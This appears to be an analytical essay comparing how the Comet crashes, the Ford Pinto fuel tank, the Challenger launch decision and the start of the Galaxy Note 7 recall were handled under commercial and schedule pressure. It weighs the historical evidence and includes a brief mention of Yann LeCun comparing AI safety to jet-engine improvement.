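This is a fair defence of the people involved, but it doesn't show that the decision was safe. Fixing every suspected fault works only if the real fault is among them, and the Air Safety Board had admitted that it knew of no satisfactory explanation. A long grounding would have looked justified in March only if officials had treated the lack of a diagnosis as a danger in itself.

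On the first of the four questions, de Havilland was competing to offer the first pressurized jet service, according to the FAA, but there is little evidence that the race shortened the original testing. Almost three years passed between the first flight and the first paying passengers. The court found that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice, though it didn't set out to examine commercial motives. The structure did have to be as light as possible to carry a profitable load, but that pressure would have existed without an American rival, and it isn't evidence that anyone skipped a test.

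Hansard's record of the Commons debate on the Elba crash contains more evidence of pressure to resume flights. An MP named Willey asked the minister, Lennox-Boyd, to speed up the inquiries because of the "serious consequences" of the grounding. Lennox-Boyd replied that he would have to face the question long before the public inquiry reported, and that he was conscious of the need for "as early action as is possible" because he knew the value of the service. He also quoted the BOAC chairman's promise of a "minute and unhurried examination". Neither man mentioned Boeing or any other competitor. A long grounding would have threatened Britain's lead, but the ordinary cost of idle aircraft is enough to explain the urgency.

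On the second question, officials cut short the search for a cause. They ended the grounding after ten weeks, while the navy was still raising wreckage. On the third, the minister's words show that he wanted to resume flights quickly, but no document shows that anyone dropped an inspection or a test for that reason. The link to commercial pressure is therefore plausible, and the link to foreign rivalry is mostly inference.

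If the Comets had stayed grounded, the 21 people on G-ALYY would not have died that day. The cabin in the tank failed 77 days after the Naples crash. A test arranged just as quickly after the Elba crash would have found the cause around 28 March, eleven days before Naples. However, Hall came to suspect the cabin partly because of the second crash. In January the engineers had less reason to order such a test, and the 18,000 cycles in the earlier test gave them a reason not to.

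### What Boeing and Douglas gained

The inquiry's report, which was on public sale, included the stress figures, the cycle counts and an explanation of the misleading test. According to Aerossurance, de Havilland also published its findings in its own magazine and discussed them with organizations overseas. British rules changed in 1956 to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already undergone strength tests.

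De Havilland had relied on "safe-life" design, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and repair or replace it before then. Boeing designed its 707 to be "fail-safe", with other parts to carry the load if one failed and features to stop cracks from spreading. New Atlas reports that Boeing publicly demonstrated this by dropping five large blades into a 707 fuselage, which leaked air but did not burst. Boeing had rolled out the 707's forerunner in 1954, before the report appeared, so the Comet can't explain the whole design. Douglas had waited for newer engines before designing its DC-8, so its engineers had a chance to use the findings early in the design, though it is unclear which ones they adopted.

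The commercial benefit is easier to see. An MP noted in Hansard (1955) that neither the Comet I nor the Comet II would now go into airline service. In October 1955 the American airline Pan Am ordered 20 Boeing 707s and 25 DC-8s. The redesigned Comet 4 opened the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, but the 707 followed on 26 October. The 707 was larger and faster, so it might have outsold the Comet anyway. De Havilland built 77 Comet 4s, while Boeing had built more than a thousand civilian 707s by 1978. Even BOAC bought some 707s.

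The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared AI safety to the gradual improvement of jet engines. In the Comet's case, the improvement spread from one company to others. A government inquiry and a competitor had published what went wrong, so Boeing and Douglas could learn from 56 deaths in the Mediterranean without losing an aircraft of their own.

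## The Ford Pinto fuel tank, 1967–1981

In the best-known account of the Pinto, the journalist Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977), Ford's engineers learned from crash tests that the fuel tank would burst, and the company sold the car anyway. De Havilland's tests, by contrast, had given its engineers false confidence in the Comet's cabin. Later scholars have kept parts of Dowie's account but rejected some of its most famous claims.

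### Dowie's case against Ford

In the late 1960s, Volkswagen and Japanese makers were winning American buyers with small, cheap cars. Ford's president, Semon Knudsen, was willing to let them have that market. Lee Iacocca, another Ford executive, argued that they would take all of it unless Ford built a small car too. Iacocca won the argument, became president, and wanted the Pinto in showrooms with the 1971 models. According to Dowie, a new car normally took about 43 months from conception to production, and Ford gave the Pinto just under 25.

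Ford saved time by starting tooling while engineers were still developing the car. Tooling means making the machines that stamp and press the parts. It takes about 18 months, and a carmaker normally starts it when the design is nearly finished. By the time the engineers found the weak tank, Dowie wrote, tooling was well under way and a change would have been very expensive.

Dowie reported eleven crash tests before production, at an average of 31 miles an hour, in which eight tanks ruptured. The three cars that passed each had an extra part: a plastic baffle between the tank and the axle, a piece of steel between the tank and the bumper, or a rubber bladder inside the tank. The baffle cost a dollar and weighed a pound. Ford put none of these parts into the production car. Iacocca had ruled that the Pinto must not weigh over 2,000 pounds or cost over $2,000. An unnamed engineer told Dowie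 that an extra $25 in production cost could price a small car out of the market. The engineer also said that Ford would have fired anyone who took the problem to Iacocca.

Dowie's last charge was that Ford lobbied for eight years against a federal rear-impact standard because an internal calculation had shown that letting people burn was cheaper than meeting the standard.

### How the tank leaked

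The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, about six inches in front of the bumper. In a hard rear-end collision, the car's light rear structure crumpled and pushed the tank forward. The filler pipe could tear out of the tank, and four bolts on the differential housing, the bulge in the middle of the axle, could puncture it. A spark could then ignite the spilled fuel.

The Pinto's fuel tank was in the same place as the tanks of most American small cars. But the gap between the tank and the rear of the car was unusually small, and the rear had little reinforcement, according to Quimbee's summary of *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*. Byron Bloch, a safety expert, told Dowie that the car was "almost designed to blow up". Under cross-examination in a later trial, he agreed that the Pinto's bumper was about the same as those of three competing cars, but added that they were all bad.

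Dowie thought Ford should have put the tank above the axle, as it did in its Capri. Harold MacDonald, the engineer in charge of the Pinto's design, had lost his father in a fuel-tank fire. He considered that position more dangerous because it brought the fuel closer to the passengers and luggage might pierce the tank. It also wouldn't work in the hatchback or the station wagon. Ford's engineers had doubts about the bladder too, since no maker had used one in a production car. Leaving out the baffle is much harder to justify on engineering grounds.

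### What Ford knew, and when

When Ford began designing the Pinto, no federal standard covered rear impacts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed one in January 1969. In the proposed test, a moving barrier would hit a stationary car from behind at 20 miles an hour, and the car could leak only a little fuel. Dowie wrote that Ford had fought such rules since 1968, but Ford publicly supported this version.

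Ford's engineers then crashed modified Mavericks, another Ford model, partly to prepare their response to the proposal. The tanks proved vulnerable at fairly low speeds, and the engineers made some changes. In August 1970, the month Pinto production began, NHTSA proposed a much harsher test, in which the car would run backwards into a fixed wall at 20 miles an hour. A wall doesn't move or crumple, so the car has to absorb all the energy. Ford tried this with a Pinto that November at 21.5 miles an hour, which is roughly equivalent to being hit by another car at 35, and the tank leaked badly.

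So at least some of the damning tests came after the launch, including the only two bladder tests that Dowie dates (December 1970 and January 1971).

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz traced what Ford did next. Late in 1970 Ford adopted the milder 1969 proposal as its own target for 1973 cars. With real Pintos available, its engineers ran more crash tests and identified several changes that might help. In October 1971 Ford officials decided not to add any of them to the current car until NHTSA clarified its position. The agency issued its standard in 1973 but applied it only starting with the 1977 models.

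Ford met its own target in 1973, and no other carmaker had adopted one like it. But the October 1971 decision is the strongest documented point against the company. Its engineers had found a weakness and some promising remedies, but Ford chose to wait for a regulator while it and other carmakers were lobbying that regulator to weaken and delay the rule. Ford built about two million more Pintos before the 1977 models.

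### The cost-benefit memo

The calculation that made the case notorious is in a 1973 memo by two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires". They wrote it for NHTSA as part of Ford's argument against stronger fuel-system rules. It dealt with rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from every manufacturer.

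Grush and Saunby estimated that parts to reduce leaks in rollovers would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137 million in all. They expected these parts to prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burn injuries a year. They valued this benefit at $49.5 million, counting $200,000 for each death, $67,000 for each injury and a small amount for other losses. The value for a death came from NHTSA, which had published a figure of $200,725 in 1972. That figure was meant to measure the loss to society and did not include Ford's expected payments to victims.

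The memo therefore can't explain why Ford launched the Pinto in 1970 or why it rejected the design changes in 1971. Dowie correctly reported that Ford sent the memo to Washington, but he also called it the internal analysis on which Ford based its delay, and most readers remembered the second claim.

His better objection to the arithmetic was that Ford had assumed one burn injury for every death, whereas a burn specialist told him the ratio was about ten to one. At that ratio, with Ford's own values, the benefit comes to about $157 million, enough to justify fitting the parts. Ford could have replied that many of those burns would be minor and shouldn't count at $67,000 each. Even so, the result depended heavily on one doubtful assumption, which favoured Ford.

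### The recall and the trials

In April 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to recall the Pinto, citing three deaths and four serious injuries. The agency found too little evidence to open an investigation. On 10 August 1977 Dowie and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader held a press conference about the car, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next day.

In May 1978 the agency concluded that the 1971–1976 Pintos were defective. Its engineers had hit each Pinto with a large, rigid car instead of using the normal barrier test. They weighted the car's nose so that it would slide underneath, and kept its headlights on to provide a spark. They also filled the Pintos' tanks with petrol instead of the usual non-flammable fluid. Two 1972 Pintos burst into flames at 35 miles an hour. Most small cars of the time would have failed at that speed, but NHTSA didn't force the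 other makers to recall theirs. Asked why not, the engineer who ran the tests said, "Just because your friends get away with shoplifting, doesn't mean you should".

Ford disputed the finding but recalled 1.5 million cars on 9 June 1978, including the Mercury Bobcat, a Pinto sold under another name. Dealers fitted a plastic shield around the likely puncture points, a longer filler pipe and a better seal.

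By then Ford had lost its most famous civil case. A Pinto had stalled on a California freeway and another car had hit it from behind. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw over $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981.

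Much of the Grimshaw case concerned how fast the other car was going when it hit the Pinto. Grimshaw's lawyers said it had braked to about 30 miles an hour, while Ford said it was doing more than 50. Both sides had plenty of evidence, and Grimshaw's lawyers accepted that even the best available fuel system would have failed at 50. Schwartz warned against treating the appeal court's opinion as a neutral history, because the judges had to read the evidence in the way that most favoured the winner. He thought it fair to hold Ford liable for some of the Pinto fires, but he found the punitive award hard to justify, since manufacturers were legally expected to balance risk against cost.

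Ford won the criminal case. In August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Pinto in Indiana, killing three teenage girls. Ford had announced the recall two months earlier, but the family's notice didn't arrive until 1979. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, the first such charge against an American company over a defective product. Local feelings were strong, according to the law professor Richard Epstein, and Ford got the trial moved about fifty miles. It spent about $1 million on its defence, while the prosecution had a budget of about $20,000. The defence showed films of similar vans hitting other cars, including the Chevrolet Vega and the Toyota Corolla, with similar damage. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980. The acquittal is weak evidence that the design was sound, because Ford had far more money than the prosecution and the criminal standard of proof is high, but the films did support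 Ford's claim that the Pinto was typical of its class.

### How many people died

Dowie wrote that, by conservative estimates, 500 people had died who would have escaped serious injury if the car hadn't caught fire, and that the number could be as high as 900. NHTSA knew of 38 rear-end collisions between 1970 and mid-1977 in which Pintos had leaked fuel or burned. These collisions killed 27 people, and another 24 survived with burns.

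NHTSA may have missed some early cases, because its national database of fatal accidents only started in 1975. But that database recorded 17 deaths in Pinto rear-end fires over the next two and a half years, or about seven a year. Dowie predicted at least 70 a year, so his figures look too high by a factor of ten or more. Even the count of 27 deaths may overstate the harm done by the tank, since the agency didn't work out how many of those people would have died in any car.

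Schwartz also reported that Pintos made up 1.9% of the cars on American roads in 1975 and 1976 and were involved in 1.9% of fatal accidents with fire. Counting deaths of every kind, the Pinto was about as safe as the AMC Gremlin, Chevrolet Vega and Datsun 510, and clearly safer than the Toyota Corolla and Volkswagen Beetle.

The Pinto's good overall figures don't show that its fuel tank was safe. Only about 15% of fatal fire crashes involved a rear impact, so a bad tank could hardly affect the totals. For deaths in rear-end fires alone, Schwartz found the Pinto somewhat worse than the average small car. He accepted that this mattered legally but rejected the word "firetrap".

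### Why the recall office saw no pattern

Dennis Gioia coordinated Ford's recalls in the 1970s and later became a management professor. By his own account, he was a child of the 1960s who distrusted big business and meant to change it, which makes him an odd fit for the story of callous executives. In *Pinto fires and personal ethics* (Gioia, 1992), he tried to explain why he hadn't acted.

He had inherited about 100 open recall campaigns, half of them about safety. The New Yorker's *The engineer's lament* adds that up to 25 reports could reach him in a day. Ford's procedure was to recall a car if a fault happened often or engineers could trace the harm directly to a defect. The Pinto fires met neither test, because only a few reports came in and people expect a car to be damaged when another one hits it.

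Gioia went to see a burnt-out Pinto and was troubled enough to call a meeting. His colleagues, who knew nothing of the crash tests or the cost-benefit memo, voted unanimously against a recall. When he later learned about the tests, he called a second meeting. The group again found no defect, because the Pinto met the modest internal standard Ford had set in 1970 and they thought all small cars crumpled like that.

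Gioia attributes this to "scripts", the mental routines people use to decide which facts matter and what to do about them. His scripts did not include moral questions. His account warrants some caution because he was explaining his own failure long afterwards, but the regulator had looked at similar evidence in 1974 and also declined to act.

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, extend this explanation to the whole company. Drawing on original documents and interviews, they argue that there was never a "decision" to market an unsafe car, and that the Pinto resulted from separate departments following their own routines. This fits the recall office well, but it fits less well with October 1971, when officials postponed specific improvements they had in front of them.

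### How much of the charge survives

The question about a rival is the easiest of the four to answer. Ford built the Pinto to compete with Volkswagen and Japanese carmakers, and Iacocca set the date accordingly. Tooling overlapped with development, and Gioia agrees that this froze the basic design. The 25-month figure is a little misleading, though, because Ford began planning in the summer of 1967, about three years before production.

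Ford ran crash tests that no rule required, so it is harder to say what it cut short. The missing step was acting on the results. The schedule probably made that harder, because engineers could not crash many real Pintos until the company had paid for the tools to build them.

The evidence that the deadline kept the safer parts out comes mainly from Dowie's unnamed engineers. No known document from before the launch shows anyone rejecting a better tank to save time. By October 1971 the launch date had passed, and Ford was waiting for the regulator. Price competition is a more likely influence than the deadline, because it lasted as long as the car was on sale. One defence of Ford is that buyers of cheap cars won't pay for safety. Gaynell Gavin, who had owned a Pinto, replies that nobody had told buyers about the risk and that many couldn't have afforded anything safer.

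Ford would probably have saved some lives by acting on the tests. The 1977 Pinto passed NHTSA's rear-impact test with a plastic baffle, the only change an agency engineer noticed, and Ford fitted a similar shield to the recalled cars. Such a part could have prevented some fires at moderate speeds, though not at 50 miles an hour. It is unknown how many of the 27 people killed would have survived with it.

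## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

Ford's recall office voted on the Pinto without knowing about the crash tests. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, by contrast, the engineers who knew its booster rockets best presented their evidence and advised against launching. Their own managers reversed that advice the same evening, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard that the engineers had advised against it.

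Challenger took off from Florida on 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board, including a schoolteacher. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. The commission printed long extracts of testimony from staff at both, which makes its report the best source on the launch decision, if readers allow for the witnesses' hindsight and self-interest.

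### How the joint worked

Each booster contained four steel segments of solid fuel, which workers stacked at the launch site. The rim of one segment slotted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around each joint to seal the gap between the metal surfaces. Putty on the inside protected the rubber from the heat.

At ignition, pressure from the burning fuel pushed the putty outwards, which compressed the air ahead of it and forced the primary O-ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the joint in the same way. The rings had to move quickly because the pressure also bent the joint and widened the gap, which was fully open after about 0.6 seconds.

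The commission found that a compressed O-ring was five times more responsive in returning to its original shape at 75°F than at 30°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The segments also fitted very tightly at the joint that failed. The ring there was probably pressed against every side of its groove, leaving no space for gas to get behind it and push it into place. In small-scale tests with the same tight fit, rings did not seal at 25°F and sealed consistently without leaking only once the temperature reached 55°F.

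The commission blamed a faulty joint design that was too sensitive to several conditions, of which temperature was only one. Challenger had stood through about seven inches of rain on the launch pad, and any water in the joint could have frozen and unseated the secondary ring. Stiff putty could also delay the pressure that the primary ring needed to seal.

### The warnings from 1977 to 1985

Thiokol's calculations had predicted that pressure would close the joint. In a 1977 test, engineers pumped water into a steel case, and the joint opened instead. Thiokol did not think this would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and his colleagues sent two memos with similar objections in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

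Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the second shuttle mission, when it eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the primary ring as a single point of failure. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters approved a waiver. But managers at Marshall and Thiokol continued to describe the secondary ring as a backup in all but the worst cases.

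A safety check then made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. They raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch because putty might hide a leak at lower pressures. But the higher pressure made holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the rubber through them. Damage at these joints had affected one of the first nine flights, but it affected more than half of the flights after the change.

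When an O-ring came back damaged in February 1984, engineers calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. A ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test, so managers judged it safe to keep flying. That left a margin of about 5%, although later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

Before Challenger's last flight, the coldest shuttle launch was on 24 January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two of the joints between booster segments and left jet-black soot in the grease behind the ring. For the first time, a secondary ring also showed the effects of heat. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely, yet concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". By the top-level review, Marshall's 18-page briefing on the problem had shrunk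 to a single chart that left out temperature.

Thiokol then tested how well the rubber followed a moving metal surface. At 100°F it stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

In June 1985 engineers opened a different joint, at the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. Its primary O-ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which meant someone had to address the problem before each flight. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

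On 31 July Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill people. Thiokol set up a task force, but by October one of its members, Robert Ebeling, was complaining that only eight to ten engineers were committed to it. His report began "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to". Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but a clerical error led to the problem being marked closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch.

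### The teleconference of 27 January

High winds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled it for 9.38 the next morning. Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at that time. When Ebeling heard this, he called Thiokol's engineers together. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, then asked for a teleconference with NASA. He also told Ebeling that the engineers, not the programme managers, should make the decision.

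The main call began at 8.45 p.m., Florida time. Thiokol's engineers presented charts, some handwritten, on the earlier damage and the effect of cold on the rings. Lund then recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the rings had flown.

The Rogers Commission heard different accounts of how NASA reacted. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past the rings on an October 1985 flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the 53°F flight was much worse. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

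Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without such a rule. Witnesses quoted him as saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the commission that he might have used some of those words, but only to argue that such a strict limit needed careful thought. He exaggerated the likely delay, since all 24 earlier flights had launched at 53°F or above, including one on 12 January 1986 at 58°F.

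Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues. They talked for about half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as any had lost in these joints and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary ring failed.

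Lund later said that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. Boisjoly described the same reversal. But Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before other flights, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

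Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 o'clock, and NASA asked for it in writing. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke up. At the launch site, McDonald had argued with Mulloy and Reinartz during the break, and he did so again after the call. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the motor's qualified temperature range.

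Reinartz decided not to report the dispute to the next level of management. Around midnight he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that the booster project had the authority to settle the question itself and had broken no launch rule. One commissioner, General Donald Kutyna, replied that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least tell the pilot.

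Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard a brief account at five in the morning, but he was outside the formal launch chain and did not pass it on. Aldrich, Jesse Moore (the NASA official in overall charge of shuttle flights), the launch director and the head of the launch site all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Rogers Commission also noted that no one had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

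### Why the temperature pattern was easy to miss

That evening, the managers looked at the flights with O-ring damage and asked whether they had been unusually cold. Counting only damage in the joints between segments, there were seven such flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The temperatures show no obvious pattern.

The mistake was leaving out the undamaged flights. Judging the effect of cold requires knowing how often the O-rings came back intact at each temperature, and a plot of only the damaged flights can't show that. The table below covers the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered, using the Rogers Commission's temperatures.

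| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–58°F | 3 | 0 |
| 63–67°F | 1 | 5 |
| 68–73°F | 2 | 5 |
| 75–81°F | 1 | 6 |

All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the case because the 65°F cutoff was chosen after looking at the data, but NASA had asked Boisjoly for this kind of number. The information was already in the two organizations' files, but neither had analysed it this way.

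The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later did a fuller calculation in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. The simplest version relates the probability of damage, p, to the temperature, T, by the equation log(p/(1−p)) = a + bT, with a and b estimated from the flight records. A negative b means that damage becomes less likely as the temperature rises.

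Damage alone would not destroy a shuttle, so they also estimated the chance that gas would get past both a damaged primary ring and the secondary one. At 31°F, the launch temperature they used, they estimated at least a 13% probability of catastrophic failure in these joints. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut that to about 2%.

These figures are uncertain, because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than the coldest previous launch and the rubber might have behaved differently at that temperature. But even at a 13% risk, Challenger would probably have survived, and the managers might then have taken its safe return as further proof that the engineers worried too much. The 2% estimate implies that these joints alone would destroy about one shuttle in every fifty launches on days when Thiokol's engineers would have raised no objection.

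### One in 100, or one in 100,000

NASA's managers believed the shuttle was far safer than its engineers did. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

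The shuttle's record could not settle the disagreement. Even if the engineers were right and the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely. That is not much lower than the chance if the managers were right.

Feynman thought NASA had treated its luck as evidence of safety. He told the commission that flying with eroded O-rings was "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return encouraged people to lower their standards a little. In the appendix, quoted in Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, he wrote that NASA management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". He especially objected that this had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly in such a dangerous machine.

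### The schedule, the satellite market and the contract

NASA was trying to fly the shuttle far more often than it could manage. It had once considered a mission every week, and in 1985 it still planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA had not provided enough resources for that schedule, and even the nine flights of 1985 strained the system.

There is some direct evidence that the schedule affected the O-ring work. Aldrich and another official said that headquarters approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, though the man who signed it denied this. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the damage and recommended continuing to fly while working faster on a solution. They also wanted to qualify a second type of putty, partly "to protect the flight program schedule". Mulloy's remark about April also shows that he was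 thinking about future launches. None of these documents explains why the launch had to happen on the morning of 28 January instead of that afternoon or later in the week.

NASA also competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for business, selling space on the shuttle to owners of communications satellites. After its own inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology said that Congress and the White House had wanted a reliable schedule at internationally competitive prices. It thought NASA had put productivity ahead of safety in trying to behave more like a business. This helps explain NASA's ambitious timetable. But the testimony about the teleconference does not mention Ariane or a satellite customer, and Challenger was carrying one of NASA's own satellites. The timetable also had other purposes, so it is hard to say how much slower it would have been without a European competitor.

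Thiokol had a more immediate reason to keep NASA happy. In 1973 it had won the booster contract, then worth an estimated $800 million, largely because its bid was low, although NASA's evaluators had ranked it last of four for design and development. The commission concluded that, at Marshall's urging, Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation against their engineers' views "to accommodate a major customer".

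That is a reasonable inference, but no witness admitted to it, and fear of losing the contract could also have made Thiokol more careful. In a memo of 22 July 1985, Boisjoly warned that if the company didn't solve the O-ring problem soon, NASA might give the work to a competitor, or a flight might fail. Competition therefore gave Thiokol a reason to repair the joint. It also gave the company a reason to please NASA, which mattered more on the night before the launch, when the easier way to do so was to agree to fly.

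### Misconduct or routine?

The commission put much of the blame on failures of communication. It thought the launch would very probably not have gone ahead if the people who made the final decision had known all the facts. The launch director said the same, although such statements are easy to make after an accident.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the best-known alternative account, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan argued that managers had followed NASA's procedures, and that those procedures had gradually led them to accept a dangerous fault. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly broken the rules and risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule.

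Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage they had not expected, studied it, and decided that the joint could tolerate it. They then regarded similar damage as normal, and needed only a small adjustment to accept slightly worse damage. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before, and formal reviews approved each one. Vaughan acknowledged that NASA was under pressure to launch, but she thought the pressure had become so routine that people no longer noticed how it affected their judgment.

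Much of the evidence fits her account. Aldrich found that the booster project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have alerted him. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying at ordinary temperatures. The commission judged that the August 1985 briefing gave headquarters enough detail to require corrective action before the next flight. Flights continued anyway, which is particularly hard to explain as a failure of communication. So better-informed officials might still have launched Challenger, unless the engineers' opposition the night before the launch had changed their minds.

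Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules is less convincing in some places. Under NASA's reporting requirements, launch constraints had to go to Aldrich's level, but Mulloy's did not. The loss of 0.171 inches on the nozzle ring was also far more than anyone had predicted. Lund and Boisjoly both remembered the teleconference as a departure from normal practice, since NASA usually demanded proof that it was safe to launch.

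Both explanations can be partly right. Years of accepted damage explain why Mulloy and Hardy found the warning unpersuasive, but they don't fully explain why Thiokol's managers gave up their recommendation two hours after making it. By then the customer had objected, but no one had produced new flight data.

### What waiting would have changed

The pressure came from NASA's own flight schedule. It cut short the response to a warning, both on the night before the launch and over the previous year, when shuttles kept flying while a small team looked for a repair. The documents provide fairly good evidence that the schedule influenced the decision to keep flying, but weaker evidence that it influenced the decision to launch that morning. They provide only indirect evidence that competition from Ariane or a rival booster maker was responsible.

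Holding to the 53°F limit would very probably have saved Challenger on that flight. The rings would have been about 25 degrees warmer than the coldest part of the failed joint, and no earlier flight at 53°F or above had been lost. But 53°F was only the coldest the rings had been on any earlier flight. That flight had produced the worst soot, and the commission's later tests found sealing unreliable at 50°F when the joint was tight. Waiting for a warmer day and then continuing to fly the same joint would have left the fault in place. Stopping flights until engineers had redesigned the joint would have removed it, and NASA had enough information to do that by August 1985.

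## The Samsung Galaxy Note 7 recall, 2016

Samsung announced a recall of its new Galaxy Note 7 phones two weeks after they went on sale, because some had caught fire. It acted much faster than NASA, which went on launching shuttles for years after it first saw damaged O-rings. But some of the replacement phones caught fire too. Samsung had found a real fault in one supplier's batteries, then failed to properly check the new batteries it was buying from another.

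### How a phone battery catches fire

In a lithium-ion cell, lithium ions move between two electrodes through a liquid called the electrolyte. The electrodes in the Note 7's cells were long strips of foil with a thin insulating sheet called the separator between them. The battery maker welded a metal tab to each electrode to carry the current, wound the layers into a roll, and sealed the roll in a soft polymer pouch. The roll swelled and shrank slightly as the phone charged and discharged.

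If the separator fails and the electrodes touch, current rushes through the point of contact and heats it. The electrolyte is flammable. In thermal runaway, the cell gets so hot that its chemical reactions produce heat faster than the heat can escape, and the cell burns or bursts. Humrick (2017), in *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires*, explains that the risk is greater when a battery is nearly fully charged and when it stores a lot of energy in a small space.

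Samsung gave the Note 7 a 3,500 milliampere-hour battery, compared with 3,000 in the previous model and 2,900 in Apple's iPhone 7 Plus. Owners couldn't remove the battery, so Samsung couldn't just mail them a replacement.

### From release to withdrawal in 52 days

The phone went on sale on 19 August 2016, and within days owners were posting pictures of burnt ones online. The Bloomberg article *Samsung Exploding Battery Crisis Began With Rush to Beat iPhone* (Lee and Lee) describes a debate inside the company over whether to recall every phone or do something less drastic. On 1 September an engineer posted on an internal bulletin board, calling for a full recall and offering to give up his bonus. The next day Koh Dong-jin, the head of Samsung's mobile division, announced that the company would replace all 2.5 million phones it had shipped.

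Samsung first told owners to switch their phones off and stop using them. A few days later it offered an interim software update to prevent overheating, which implied that owners could keep using their phones.

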